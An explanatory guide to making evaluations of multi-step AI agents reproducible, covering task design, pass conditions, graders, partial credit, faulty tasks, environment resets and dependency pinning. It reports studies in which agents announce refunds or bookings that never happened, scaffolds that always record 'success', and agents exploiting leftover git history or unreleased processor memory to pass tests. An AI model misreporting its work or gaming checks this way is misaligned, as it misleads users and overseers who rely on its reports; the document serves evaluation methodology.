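# Reproducible evaluation of AI agents on multi-step tasks

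## What an agent evaluation measures and what makes it reproducible

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools that read and change files, databases, websites or whole computers. For example, an airline's customer service agent might look up a reservation, cancel it, book another and issue a refund, which changes the airline's records, whereas a question-answering model only outputs text. In an agent evaluation, an evaluator gives the agent a task, lets it act and scores the result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that organisations use these scores to approve a release, to expand what an agent may do on its own, or to withdraw a version. These decisions are poorly supported if nobody can reproduce the score.

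*A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a backbone language model and a harness. The model produces text. The program around it, the *scaffold*, gives the model its tools, manages how much of the history the model reads, and controls when the work stops. Many sources call the scaffold the "agent harness". The *evaluation harness* is the separate infrastructure that sets up, runs, records and grades the tests, and adds up the scores.

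An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one small model, GPT-5.4 nano, with several scaffolds on StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a student's academic year. On the tasks that depend on details from much earlier in the year, the model passed 39% with a general-purpose scaffold, 62 to 67% with one built for long memory, and 73% with the scaffold Li and colleagues designed. A reported score is therefore incomplete unless it names the scaffold as well as the model.

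### One trial from start to finish

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight-booking agent as an example. A slightly fuller version, with invented details, can introduce the parts of an evaluation.

A *task* is one test, with an instruction, a starting environment and a pass condition. The instruction might be to book a customer named Ortiz on the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Chicago on 3 May. The *environment* is everything the agent can see and change, here a database of flights, customers and reservations, and the booking tools that act on it. The pass condition might be that the database ends up with exactly one new reservation, for the right customer on the right flight, and no other changes.

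A *trial* is one attempt by an agent at one task. The evaluation harness loads a fresh copy of the database and gives the instruction to the scaffold, which passes it to the model with a description of the tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request, in this case to search for flights on that route and date. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The search returns four flights, two of them direct. The model then looks up the customer's record, finds two people named Ortiz, and makes another call to identify the right one. It calls the booking tool, which returns an error because the fare has expired, so the model searches again and books at the new price. Finally, it writes a message without a tool call, which the scaffold treats as the end of the trial. A trial can also end because the agent reaches its limit on steps, time or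 money.

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of electricity-grid engineering, defines the same loop in symbols. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and selects an action *a*ₜ from a permitted set. The simulator or tool returns feedback, which becomes the next observation *o*ₜ₊₁, and the loop continues until the agent gives a final answer or the budget runs out. The paper's full task description has six components: the possible observations, the permitted actions, the simulation environment, the constraints, a hidden evaluator, and an optional memory. A question-answering test, by comparison, needs little more than a question and an evaluator.

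A finished trial leaves a *transcript*, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, and an *end state*, which is the condition of the environment when the trial stops. A *grader*, which may be a program, a model or a person, uses one or both to decide whether the trial passed. For the booking task, a short database query would be enough. A *run* is one pass over a whole benchmark, with one trial per task, and its score is usually the share of trials that passed. Terminology varies in published work. "Trajectory" and "trace" usually mean the transcript, "outcome" often means the end state, and "run" may mean a single trial.

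### What the agent reports and what it leaves behind

In Anthropic's example, an agent's closing message may read "Your flight has been booked" while the database contains no reservation. The trial has then failed, however clear and courteous the message. Judging the answer is enough to judge success in question answering, where text is all the system is asked to produce, but it is not enough for an agent.

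Agents often report completing actions that the final state shows they did not complete. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 published trials from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final state with the required one. In 616 of the 1,730 failed trials, the agent's last message still announced a completed action; one airline agent confirmed a refund of $686 that appeared nowhere in the database. Such false claims occurred in 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also inspect and change things. Advani does not treat that second check as the proven cause, which seems right given that only one domain has it, with 15 cases. The labels came from matching phrases in the closing messages. Human readers agreed with them in 91.5% of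 a sample of 200, so the percentages are approximate, but the errors are too few to change the overall pattern.

More recent models also report success on tasks they have failed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to control a simulated robot and had to judge from camera images and sensor readings whether they had finished. Three combinations of model and scaffold made 75 attempts each, and wrongly reported success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), which tests agents on calendars, notes, reminders and email, found missing, incomplete or misdirected writes to those tools in 95.4% of the runs that did not pass, often alongside plausible intermediate output. Someone grading only the agents' prose would have missed many of these failures.

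The claim of success may come from the scaffold rather than the model's judgement. Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and web apps where the agent records "success" or "fail" in a status field at the end. Two of the four scaffolds wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome, so a grader that relied on the field could not have told which of their finished runs had succeeded.

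The agent's answer still matters. If the task is to find out a company's revenue, the evaluation should check the answer. An end-state check can only establish that the environment meets the condition someone wrote down. Anthropic describes a tau2-bench trial that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the written condition, although it had found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen.

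### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Suppose a team reports that its agent passes 62% of a benchmark, and a reader asks whether the result is reproducible. The reader could mean any of three things.

The narrowest is *re-grading*, which applies the grading code to the stored trials again, without running the agent, to check whether the score is still 62%. If the grader is an ordinary program, every verdict should be the same, and a difference points to a fault or a missing file. A model judge, which is a language model used as the grader, may give different verdicts on the same trials. In LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) audited, the judging system writes new criteria for each task every time it grades, so the same work can be graded against different criteria.

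The reader might instead want the team to repeat the evaluation with new trials, keeping the model, scaffold, tasks and settings the same. The new score need not be exactly 62%, but it should come from the same distribution, with the same typical value and spread. The spread can be wide. Scores from 23 runs of one LiveMCPBench configuration ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with both the agent's behavior and the judge's scoring varying between runs.

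Or the reader may be asking whether another team, using its own machines, would also conclude, for example, that one agent is better than another.

Scientists use several sets of standard terms for these distinctions. The international vocabulary of measurement, JCGM (2012), defines *precision* as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements under specified conditions. *Repeatability* is precision when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and the measurements are made over a short period. *Reproducibility* is precision when locations, operators and measuring systems differ.

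*New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, distinguishes reproducing a result from replicating it. A different team *reproduces* a result with the original authors' files and code, and *replicates* it with materials developed independently. Before 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round, so a computing paper from 2019 may use them in the opposite sense to one from 2021.

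The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. New trials produce new data, so under these definitions only re-grading existing trials clearly counts as reproducibility.

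| What someone does | What stays the same | What should agree | Nearest standard term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grades stored trials | Trials and grading code | Every verdict, if the grader is a deterministic program | Reproducibility (National Academies) |
| Repeats the evaluation | Team, model, scaffold, tasks, environment, settings | The distribution of scores | Repeatability (JCGM) |
| Evaluates again as another team on other machines | The question, and perhaps the tasks and code | The conclusion | Reproducibility (JCGM); reproduced or replicated, depending on whose materials the team uses (ACM) |

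In the table, "reproducibility" refers to both the weakest requirement and the strongest, which is a good reason to state plainly what was repeated and which results agreed.

The demands are also separate in practice. Re-grading the same outputs can give identical results even if the agent scores differently when it is run again next week, and a score that stays stable for years can still be wrong. The National Academies note that if an error in any code goes unnoticed, running the code again may return the same error. For example, Anthropic found a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…", and re-grading with the same code would have rejected the answer every time.

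The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) defined sufficient agreement between teams as results within a tolerance acceptable for that kind of experiment, with differences too small to change the paper's main claims. This standard suits agent evaluations well. If one team measures 62% and a second measures 59%, the second result probably confirms the claim that the agent passes more than half of these tasks, but it may well undermine the claim that the agent beats a rival that scored 60%.

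An evaluator can rarely get matching transcripts from repeated runs, and none of these definitions requires them. Zhang and colleagues list what can change an agent's sequence of actions even when the task is frozen: random sampling in the model's output, updates to a hosted model, the timing of tool calls, and the agent's choices when a simulator fails. They instead ask that the simulator and scoring code give the same grades when a fixed sequence of actions is resubmitted, and that repeated tests of the agent give statistically stable values of the declared measures.

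Their results show why an evaluation should not require matching steps. In one task, the agent had to repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant by changing four control settings, and it passed if the repaired model met all eight quality tests within five rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each succeeded in all ten sessions, but they reached different settings. The median final settings were 1, 5, 1 and 5 for Opus, and 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 3.5 for Sonnet. Anthropic also advises against grading a fixed order of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not thought of.

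### Why agents are harder to test repeatably

Question-answering models vary between attempts as well, so randomness alone does not explain the difficulty.

An agent's results depend partly on its environment. El Filali and Bedar observe that an agent's input includes not only the prompt but also the tool interfaces and the initial state of the environment, including the folder structure and cache contents. Each of these can differ between two evaluations that are described identically. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists tool versions, environment drift, prompts and sampling as factors to which agent results are highly sensitive. The memory and processor time available to a trial can also matter. Incomplete descriptions make the problem worse. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) argues that two papers using the same benchmark and model will disagree if the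 harness is under-specified.

The environment alone can also determine whether a trial succeeds. In a second grid task, which required agents to pick out the most dangerous short circuits, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 70% of trials and a small Qwen model in none. The agents failed mainly because they had trouble operating the simulation software, and only rarely because they misjudged the danger. Whether trouble with the software should count against an agent depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A new version of the simulator could change the score even if the model stayed the same.

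Errors can also accumulate over a long task. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record at step 3 carries the mistake into everything it does afterwards, whereas a model that gets one test question wrong starts the next afresh. Anthropic writes that agents' mistakes "can propagate and compound". If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any error makes the task fail, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. For 50 steps, that is about 61% when *p* is 0.99 and about 36% when *p* is 0.98. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, as the booking agent did with its expired fare, so the formula underestimates their chance of success. But it shows how a difference too small to notice at any one step, such as a search tool that fails slightly more often, can become a large difference in the score.

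The last difficulty is that the grade can depend on how the agent stops, which has no real counterpart in question answering. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, with tasks such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The agent saw only a camera image, got no signal that an action had worked, and had to end with a report on the state of the task. They scored each episode twice. *W* is 1 if the house ends in the required state. *B* also requires the agent's last action to be a report that matches that state. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B scored almost the same on *W* (40.4% and 39.9%), but 37.1% and 17.4% on *B*. InternVL often completed the task and then kept acting until it ran out of steps.

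Either measure can be reasonable. Someone who wants the lamp on may not care about the report, while someone who has to know when to send the next instruction will. But two teams could test the same models on the same tasks, and one could conclude that the models are equal while the other concludes that one is twice as good, only because their graders treat the ending differently. Limits and scaffolds have a similar effect. Every *CodeActionBench* attempt that ended without a claim had hit a limit on tool calls or time, and four of those attempts had succeeded. Li and colleagues added a guard to their scaffolds that sends the agent back to work if it tries to stop before attempting every task, so an evaluator without that guard would be testing a somewhat different agent.

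### The order of work

An evaluator does best to make these decisions in order, because each one constrains those after it. The first is to define the task and its pass condition, including what counts as a proper ending. The second is to set the starting state, which must be the same for every trial, and to decide how to handle any website, outside service or real system that the task touches. The third is to choose a grader that can read the final state of this environment. A program should do the checking where it can, and a model judge or a person where it cannot. The evaluator then looks for trials in which the agent passed without doing the work.

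It makes sense only after that to fix the model, the scaffold and the computing resources, and to run enough trials to estimate the score's uncertainty. The last step is publication, with the tasks and grading code versioned and the trials saved, so that a sceptical reader can re-grade the old trials before paying for new ones.

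## Writing a task with a clear pass condition

Real work rarely comes with a pass condition. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and last month the agent refunded a whole order when only one item had arrived damaged. The shop wants a test that would catch the same mistake, but it has only the customer's complaint and a manager's note: "Sort out the refund on 1047 and log it." Someone who knows the shop could act on that note, but nobody could write a grader from it because it doesn't specify how much to refund, where the log is or what a correct entry looks like.

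Incidents like this are still the best place to start, and Anthropic recommends beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. A team can find them in its bug tracker, its support queue and the checks that staff already do by hand before a release. This number is enough early in an agent's development because changes tend to have large effects then, but a mature agent needs more tasks and harder ones. Tasks collected this way make the agent that failed them look worse than a rival whose failures nobody collected, so they are better for checking that a known fault has been fixed than for ranking competing products.

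Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an attempt and could pass the task themselves. The manager's note fails this test because experts might disagree about whether the refund should include postage, or whether the log entry should be in the order's notes or a spreadsheet. An evaluator can easily check for such disagreements by showing two colleagues the instruction and a few made-up end states, then asking for their verdicts before they see the grader. Where they disagree, the instruction probably needs another sentence.

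### The refund task

Here is an invented task that settles these questions. The environment consists of a folder, /shop, and a copy of a shop's database. Order 1047 has two items, item 1 at £40 and item 2 at £25, and its notes include a customer message saying that item 2 arrived damaged. The file /shop/refunds.csv lists earlier refunds, one per line. The agent has tools to look up orders, issue refunds, and read and write files. The refund tool adds one row to the database's refunds table and changes nothing else.

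The instruction is:

> One item on order 1047 arrived damaged. Read the customer's message in the order's notes to find out which. Refund the full price of that item with the refund tool, and refund nothing else. Then add one line to the end of /shop/refunds.csv, in the form order,item,amount. Give the amount in pounds, with two decimal places and no currency sign, as in 1032,1,18.50. Do not change anything else in the database or in /shop.

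The trial passes if all of the following are true when it ends:

1. The refunds table has its earlier rows, unchanged, and exactly one new row, for £25.00 on item 2 of order 1047.
2. The file refunds.csv has its earlier lines, unchanged, followed by exactly one new line: 1047,2,25.00.
3. Outside the refunds table and refunds.csv, nothing in the database or in /shop has changed.

The *reference solution*, which is known to be correct, is a short script that doesn't use a model. It looks up order 1047, calls the refund tool for £25.00 on item 2, and appends the line `1047,2,25.00` to the file.

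The pass condition does not cover the agent's closing message or the order of the two actions, because neither matters to the shop. It also does not cover temporary files outside /shop, which the instruction does not forbid. An agent fails if it repeats last month's mistake and refunds £65, or if it writes "£25" in the file. The second failure is fair only because the instruction gives the format and an example.

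### Stating everything the grader checks

Anthropic advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks, and its guide gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. An audit found that a task could ask for a script without giving a file path, while its tests looked for the script at one particular path. An agent could write a good script and fail because of where it saved it. A later audit by Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarks as Software*, found a similar fault in a task named query-optimize, where the test required the database file to stay identical, byte for byte, but the instruction did not mention this.

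*Relic* (2026) allows an evaluator to hide test instances from the agent, but not requirements. If the specification asks for a program that handles all valid JSON files, a JSON file the agent has never seen is a fair test. But if the specification asks for JSON and CSV, testing YAML as well adds a requirement.

One way to find such additions is to quote, for each check in the grader, the clause of the instruction that supports it. *TestJack* (2026), an audit method for coding benchmarks, uses the same criterion, classifying a requirement as explicit if the auditor can quote a clause that states it and implicit otherwise. Some implicit requirements are fair because any reader would infer them. For example, the shop's agent does not need to be told to refund the customer who placed the order. Where it is unclear whether a reader would infer the requirement, *TestJack* attributes the failure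 to the prompt and does not count it against the agent.

Small differences in wording matter too. Anthropic reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found several tasks that asked agents to optimise to a stated score but were graded on whether they exceeded it. An agent that stopped at the stated score, as instructed, failed, while one that ignored the instruction and continued could pass. This is worse than random error because it favours agents that disregard their instructions.

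When an instruction and a grader disagree, the task's author can change either. For Terminal-Bench, the AI company Z.ai edited the instructions to include what the tests expected. Buchanan and colleagues more often loosened the tests to accept any correct solution, reasoning that spelling out the grader's expectation can give away part of the answer, but for query-optimize they added the restriction to the instruction. It seems right to add a requirement to the instruction if a user would care about it, and to change the test if the requirement is an accident of how someone wrote the test.

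METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks that are self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both humans and agents, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with a project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so a good score on the refund task probably overstates how well an agent would handle the manager's note. *AM-Bench* (2026) makes the request vague but keeps the pass condition exact, so the evaluator still knows what a pass means. It has 48 fully specified tasks and six underspecified variants of each, and it grades all seven versions against the same intended outcome. The difference in scores shows how much the missing information lowers the agent's performance.

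### Running the reference solution

Before any agent attempts the task, the evaluator should run the reference solution in a fresh copy of the environment and grade the result. If it fails, either the task is impossible or the grader is wrong. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a case in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. In one Django task, a database problem unrelated to the bug makes the tests of existing features fail even with the reference fix in place, so agents' scores on that task are meaningless unless the problem is repaired.

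The check is worth repeating after release because outside changes can break a task. Buchanan and colleagues built a command that maintainers can run at any time to recreate a task's environment and run its reference solution. They had also used language models to label the faults in each task, but the cheaper models' labels often differed on which tasks outside changes had broken. Rerunning the solution exposed those breakages without relying on the labels.

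A reference solution shows that the grader accepts one correct answer, but not that it accepts other correct answers or rejects wrong ones. For the refund task, the evaluator could also submit a £65 refund, a £40 refund and a correct refund with no line in the file, all of which should fail. The reference solution also doesn't show that the instruction is sufficient, because its author already knew the answer. It is better to test this with a person who has seen only the instruction. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It does this mainly to time them, but each success is also evidence that the instruction contains enough information to complete the task.

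### When the right action is to do nothing

If every task in the shop's set involves a damaged item, an agent that refunds any item a customer complains about will do very well. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested web search in its Claude app, so it wrote some questions that needed a search (the weather) and some that did not (who founded Apple). The shop could add an order where the customer complained after the shop's 30-day limit. The correct end state would have no new refund and no new line in refunds.csv.

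But an agent that crashes at the first step would leave exactly that end state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, reports a similar case on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. An agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because the benchmark includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket.

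The remedy is to require output that only an agent that understood the case would produce. The shop's instruction could require the agent to record any refusal in a second file, with the order number and a reason from a fixed list, and the grader could check that entry along with the absence of a refund. It is also worth running a do-nothing agent on the whole set before any real one, to check that it scores zero as it should.

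### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

The refund task is all-or-nothing. So are METR's 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes each as a set of instructions, a field for the solution, and a scorer that marks success or failure. Anthropic instead recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but does not process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, but all-or-nothing scoring gives both zero. Partial credit is most useful to developers working on hard tasks, where nearly every trial fails and the pass rate cannot show whether the agent is improving.

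The problem with partial credit is choosing the weights. Suppose each of the three parts of the refund task's pass condition is worth a third. An agent that refunds the right item but forgets the line in the file scores two thirds. An agent that refunds both items and writes the correct line also scores two thirds, though it has given away £40. An agent that does nothing scores one third because it hasn't changed anything else. Changing the weights or splitting one part into two would change these scores. All-or-nothing scoring avoids this problem because dividing the same condition into more checks doesn't change the result. It is also closer to what the shop wants to know, which is whether someone has to redo the work.

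The shop could use a hybrid rule that gives no credit unless the refund is correct and there are no other changes, four fifths of the marks if both conditions hold, and full marks if the line is also in the file.

The choice of pass rule can decide which agent ranks first. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard scores coding agents at 196 checkpoints under three pass rules, strict, iso and core. GPT-5.6 Sol solves 14% under strict, 32% under iso and 71% under core. Among the top four entries, GPT-6 Astra leads on strict, GPT-5.6 Sol on iso and Claude Opus 5.5 on core. The gaps are only a few points, so the order may be partly chance, but anyone who chose the rule after seeing the results could have chosen the winner. The evaluator should therefore fix the rule in advance. For most purposes, the evaluator should report the all-or-nothing pass rate as the headline figure and store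 the result of every check so that others can apply a different rule later.

### How faulty tasks distort scores

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. Anthropic's guide attributes the rise to both corrected faults and a less constrained scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's own team, breaks down the rise. Changing the scaffold to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grades of eight tasks by hand and removing one task whose dataset was no longer online raised it to 95%. These figures don't fully separate the two effects, because the original scaffold's 42% might also have risen with corrected grading. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a hand-checked score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code.

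Some of the faults came from a sensible allowance for variation between runs. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, which widens with the spread of the three results. When all three results were identical, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other tasks had ambiguous wording, and the grader failed valid interpretations. These faults were hard to notice when the team built the benchmark and the best agents scored around 20%, but became obvious once an agent could do nearly all the work.

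Faulty tasks affect some agents' scores more than others. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and in 16 of those the tests did not match the instruction. After repairs, the pass rate across all agents tested rose from 5% to 80% on one task, polyglot-c-py. Individual agents' scores changed by up to 12 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose three places in the ranking, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy, probably because most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them. The overall ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.958), so the old version could still separate strong agents from weak ones but was unreliable for comparing agents with similar scores.

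Anthropic writes that when frontier models have a 0% pass rate on a task over many trials, such as 100, the task is most often broken. If an agent's true chance of passing is *p*, it fails *k* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For 100 trials, that is about 0.6% when *p* is 0.05, but 37% when *p* is 0.01. A hundred failures therefore suggest that the task is either broken or extremely hard. It makes sense to suspect a fault first, because leading agents now pass most tasks in many benchmarks, so few sound tasks remain entirely out of reach. Three of the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired had a pass rate of zero across all agents. Each had either failed correct work or lacked something the agent needed. After repair, the pass rates were 53%, 23% and 7%, so the last task is evidently hard as well.

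An evaluator should read some of the passed trials as well as the failed ones, because looking for faults only among failures biases the score upward. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it reviewed failed trials and identified seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called the procedure "highly biased", since reviewing failures can only uncover faults that lower the score. Other faults raise it. In Terminal-Bench's overfull-hbox task, a broken build had left the tests with no correct answer to compare against, and the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

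Even careful teams end up revising many of their tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) removed 15 of the suite's original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. The share of faulty tasks an evaluator can tolerate depends on the claim being tested. If 2% of tasks are impossible to pass, a perfect agent scores 98%. That hardly matters when testing whether an agent can complete half the tasks, but it makes a claim of 99% reliability impossible to test. For claims like that, METR (2026) wants the share of faulty tasks to be far below 1%.

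## Starting every trial from the same state

Suppose an evaluator runs the refund task twice without resetting the data in between. The first agent correctly refunds item 2 and adds its line to refunds.csv. The second agent gets the same instruction, but the database already contains a £25 refund and the file already ends in `1047,2,25.00`. A careful agent would probably conclude that someone has dealt with the complaint, and stop. A careless one would refund the customer again. If the grader compares the end state with the shop's original data, the careful agent passes without doing anything. If it compares the end state with the data at the start of that trial, the careful agent fails and the careless one passes.

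Whenever an agent changes its environment, the next trial starts from a different state unless the environment is reset. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning problems, treats the reset as part of the environment's definition because, without one, later tasks can inherit hidden state and the results then depend on the order of the tasks. The environment matters less in reasoning problems than it does in a shop. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues also requires evaluators to clear all old data before each new task and to freeze the environment when they release the benchmark.

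### Four ways to reset

The most common method is to delete the environment after each trial and create a new one. A *container* runs programs in isolation, with their own files, network and processes, but shares the host computer's operating-system kernel. It starts from an *image*, a read-only package of the programs, libraries and settings it needs. The agent's changes are written to a temporary layer on top of the image, so deleting the container removes them, and it also ends the agent's background processes. SWE-bench, the set of real bug reports, uses this method. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, describes a separate sandbox for each question, whose image contains the repository as it was before the real fix.

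A fresh container does not restore anything stored outside it. Databases often keep their data in a host folder that outlives the container, and evaluators often share a download cache between containers to save time. A fresh container also does not reset the clock, which comes from the host.

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a state that the evaluator can restore later. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including the kernel, and a snapshot of one can hold its disk, memory and running programs. This suits desktop tasks that begin with a spreadsheet open or a form half filled in. These snapshots are larger than containers and usually slower to restore. After a restore, the machine's clock may show the day of the snapshot or jump to the present, depending on the settings, and saved logins may have expired.

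Some tools save a running container in the same way. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes using one called CRIU to capture a browser's memory along with the container's files. Its setup closes open network connections during the restore so that each copy can make new ones. An evaluator can also use the same tool to start trials from a deliberately untidy state. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests how well coding agents take over unfinished work. It replays another agent's commands in a fresh environment, saves the result, and gives every trial its own copy.

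The evaluator can load a saved copy of the database before each trial. This restores the records but not the files, the search index, the application's cache or any jobs waiting in a queue. Deleting the rows the agent added is quicker but less thorough. For example, if a refunds table numbers its rows automatically, the first trial's refund may be number 57 and the second's number 58, even though the first was deleted. A grader that looks for number 57 will then fail the second trial.

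Finally, the evaluator can track the files with a version control tool such as git and return to a fixed commit, a saved version of the file tree. This is fast, and it makes the agent's changes easy to inspect. But the usual reset command restores only the files that git tracks. New files, build caches and installed packages remain unless the evaluator removes them separately, and the repository may still contain a history of earlier work.

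Most environments need a combination of these methods. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, argues that restoring a trial requires not only saved files but also the conversation, the database, the clocks, the random seeds, the package versions and the pending jobs. None of the four methods can reset accounts or data held by other companies' services. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains agents on phones, gives social media posts as an example of what a local reset cannot undo. A full reset of a phone also takes several minutes, so the system usually returns to the home screen instead and leaves changed files and clipboard contents in place. This may be good for training an agent to cope with leftover changes, but it would make test scores depend on what the previous agent did.

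### Pinning what the environment is made from

A reset restores a saved starting state, but another team, or the same team a year later, may have to rebuild that state. *Pinning* a component means fixing its exact version so that later builds use the same one.

Evaluators usually build a container image from a recipe called a Dockerfile. The Dockerfile might start from an image labelled `python:3.13-slim` and install a list of packages. The publisher can move that label to a newer build, and a package listed without a version number installs at whatever version is newest that day, so the same recipe can produce a different image six months later. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes three standards for a rebuilt image: it is identical in every bit, it contains the same components at the same versions, or it merely finishes building.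 An agent evaluation needs at least the same versions. The easiest way to get them is to keep the built image and refer to it by its *digest*, a code calculated from its contents that changes if they do. The recipe is still worth keeping, because an image typically runs on only one type of processor and is hard to inspect or modify.

| What to pin | How to pin it | What could go wrong in the refund task |
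|---|---|---|
| Image | Refer to it by digest | An updated base image changes how the file tools behave |
| Packages | List the exact version of every package, including those that other packages install | A new version of a library writes line endings that the grader rejects |
| Data | Store the database copy and the /shop folder with a digest of each | Someone edits the notes on order 1047, so a different item is the damaged one |
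| Random seeds | Fix the seed of any program that generates data or simulates a customer | The customer's message is worded less clearly in some trials |
| System time | Give the environment a fixed date | A refund that was allowed in May is too late in June |

The date is part of the starting state, but it is easy to forget because it needs no setup. Suppose the shop gives refunds only within 30 days of delivery, and order 1047 arrived on 1 May. The agent should issue the refund if the trial runs on 20 May and refuse it if the trial runs on 10 June, even though the instruction and the database are the same. If the agent learns the date only from the order tool, that tool can return the same date in every trial.

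Packages cause trouble because a project typically accepts a range of versions and a fresh build installs the newest one in that range. A later release may be incompatible with the project's old code, and the tests then fail whatever the agent does. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a task based on Tokio, a Rust library, that failed because of mismatched dependencies. Pinning three packages to exact versions (rand 0.8.5, rand_core 0.6.4 and getrandom 0.2.15) fixed it.

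Pinning can also preserve a fault. The same report describes an image for a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, with the installation tool setuptools pinned to version 68.0.0. That version printed a warning about outdated features, which made the grader fail the task. The evaluator should therefore run the reference solution before pinning anything. *RSI-Atlas* (2026), which asks agents to improve published research methods, similarly requires the starting code to complete a short run on real data before any agent sees the task. For one chain of eleven papers on image recognition, all eleven models had to train, save their progress and resume in an image with 117 pinned dependencies.

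Even with a pinned image, trials can differ if the task downloads something while it runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed, pre-built images but gave its agents internet access. The release notes for the next version, Terminal-Bench (2026), list nine tasks whose outside dependencies had changed since the benchmark was built. Buchanan and colleagues counted slightly more, finding that packages, services or web content had changed in 43% of the 28 tasks that needed repair. They removed the outside dependencies where possible and pinned the rest. For the refund task, this means installing every library in advance and turning off the network, since nothing in the task needs it. Tasks that have to use live websites need other methods.

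It helps if the evaluation harness enforces these choices. *Roller* (2026), a system for collecting agents' transcripts, writes a lock file that ties each run to digests of the task files, the model and scaffold settings, and the exact images. If someone resumes an interrupted run, Roller checks the lock file before reusing earlier trials. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) describes a stricter harness that will not resume a run if the code, dependencies or environment have changed. Without such a check, a run could combine trials from different environments, and the final score would not show it.

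### What one trial leaves for the next

Leftover state can raise a score as well as lower it. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history from previous trials. Restoring the current files would not have prevented this if the earlier work was still in the history. The remedy is to give each trial a new copy of the repository, made from a source that no agent has touched. (A project's own history can also contain the answer, which is a separate problem.)

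Other leftovers are harder to see and remain even after every file on the disk is restored. KernelBench, which tests code written for graphics processors, failed to clear the correct answers from the processor's memory. Zhu and colleagues report that agents could get the right result by reading outside the memory assigned to their program.

Work that is still running when a trial ends can undo a reset. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) demonstrated this with fixed sequences of tool calls and no model. Trial A asked a local service to change a stored value, and the service made the change after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Trial B then began with fresh task files but used the same service. In all 150 pairs with a delay, A's change arrived after B had set its own starting value, and B failed because of it. In the other 50 pairs, which had no delay,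 B's setup overwrote the change and B was unaffected.

Two remedies brought the number of affected pairs to zero. One was to store each trial's values under separate names. The other was to wait for A's operation to finish, then restore the starting value and check it before B began. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays themselves, so 150 in 200 is not an estimate of how often this happens in real benchmarks. But the experiment shows why the evaluator has to finish or cancel pending work before restoring the data.

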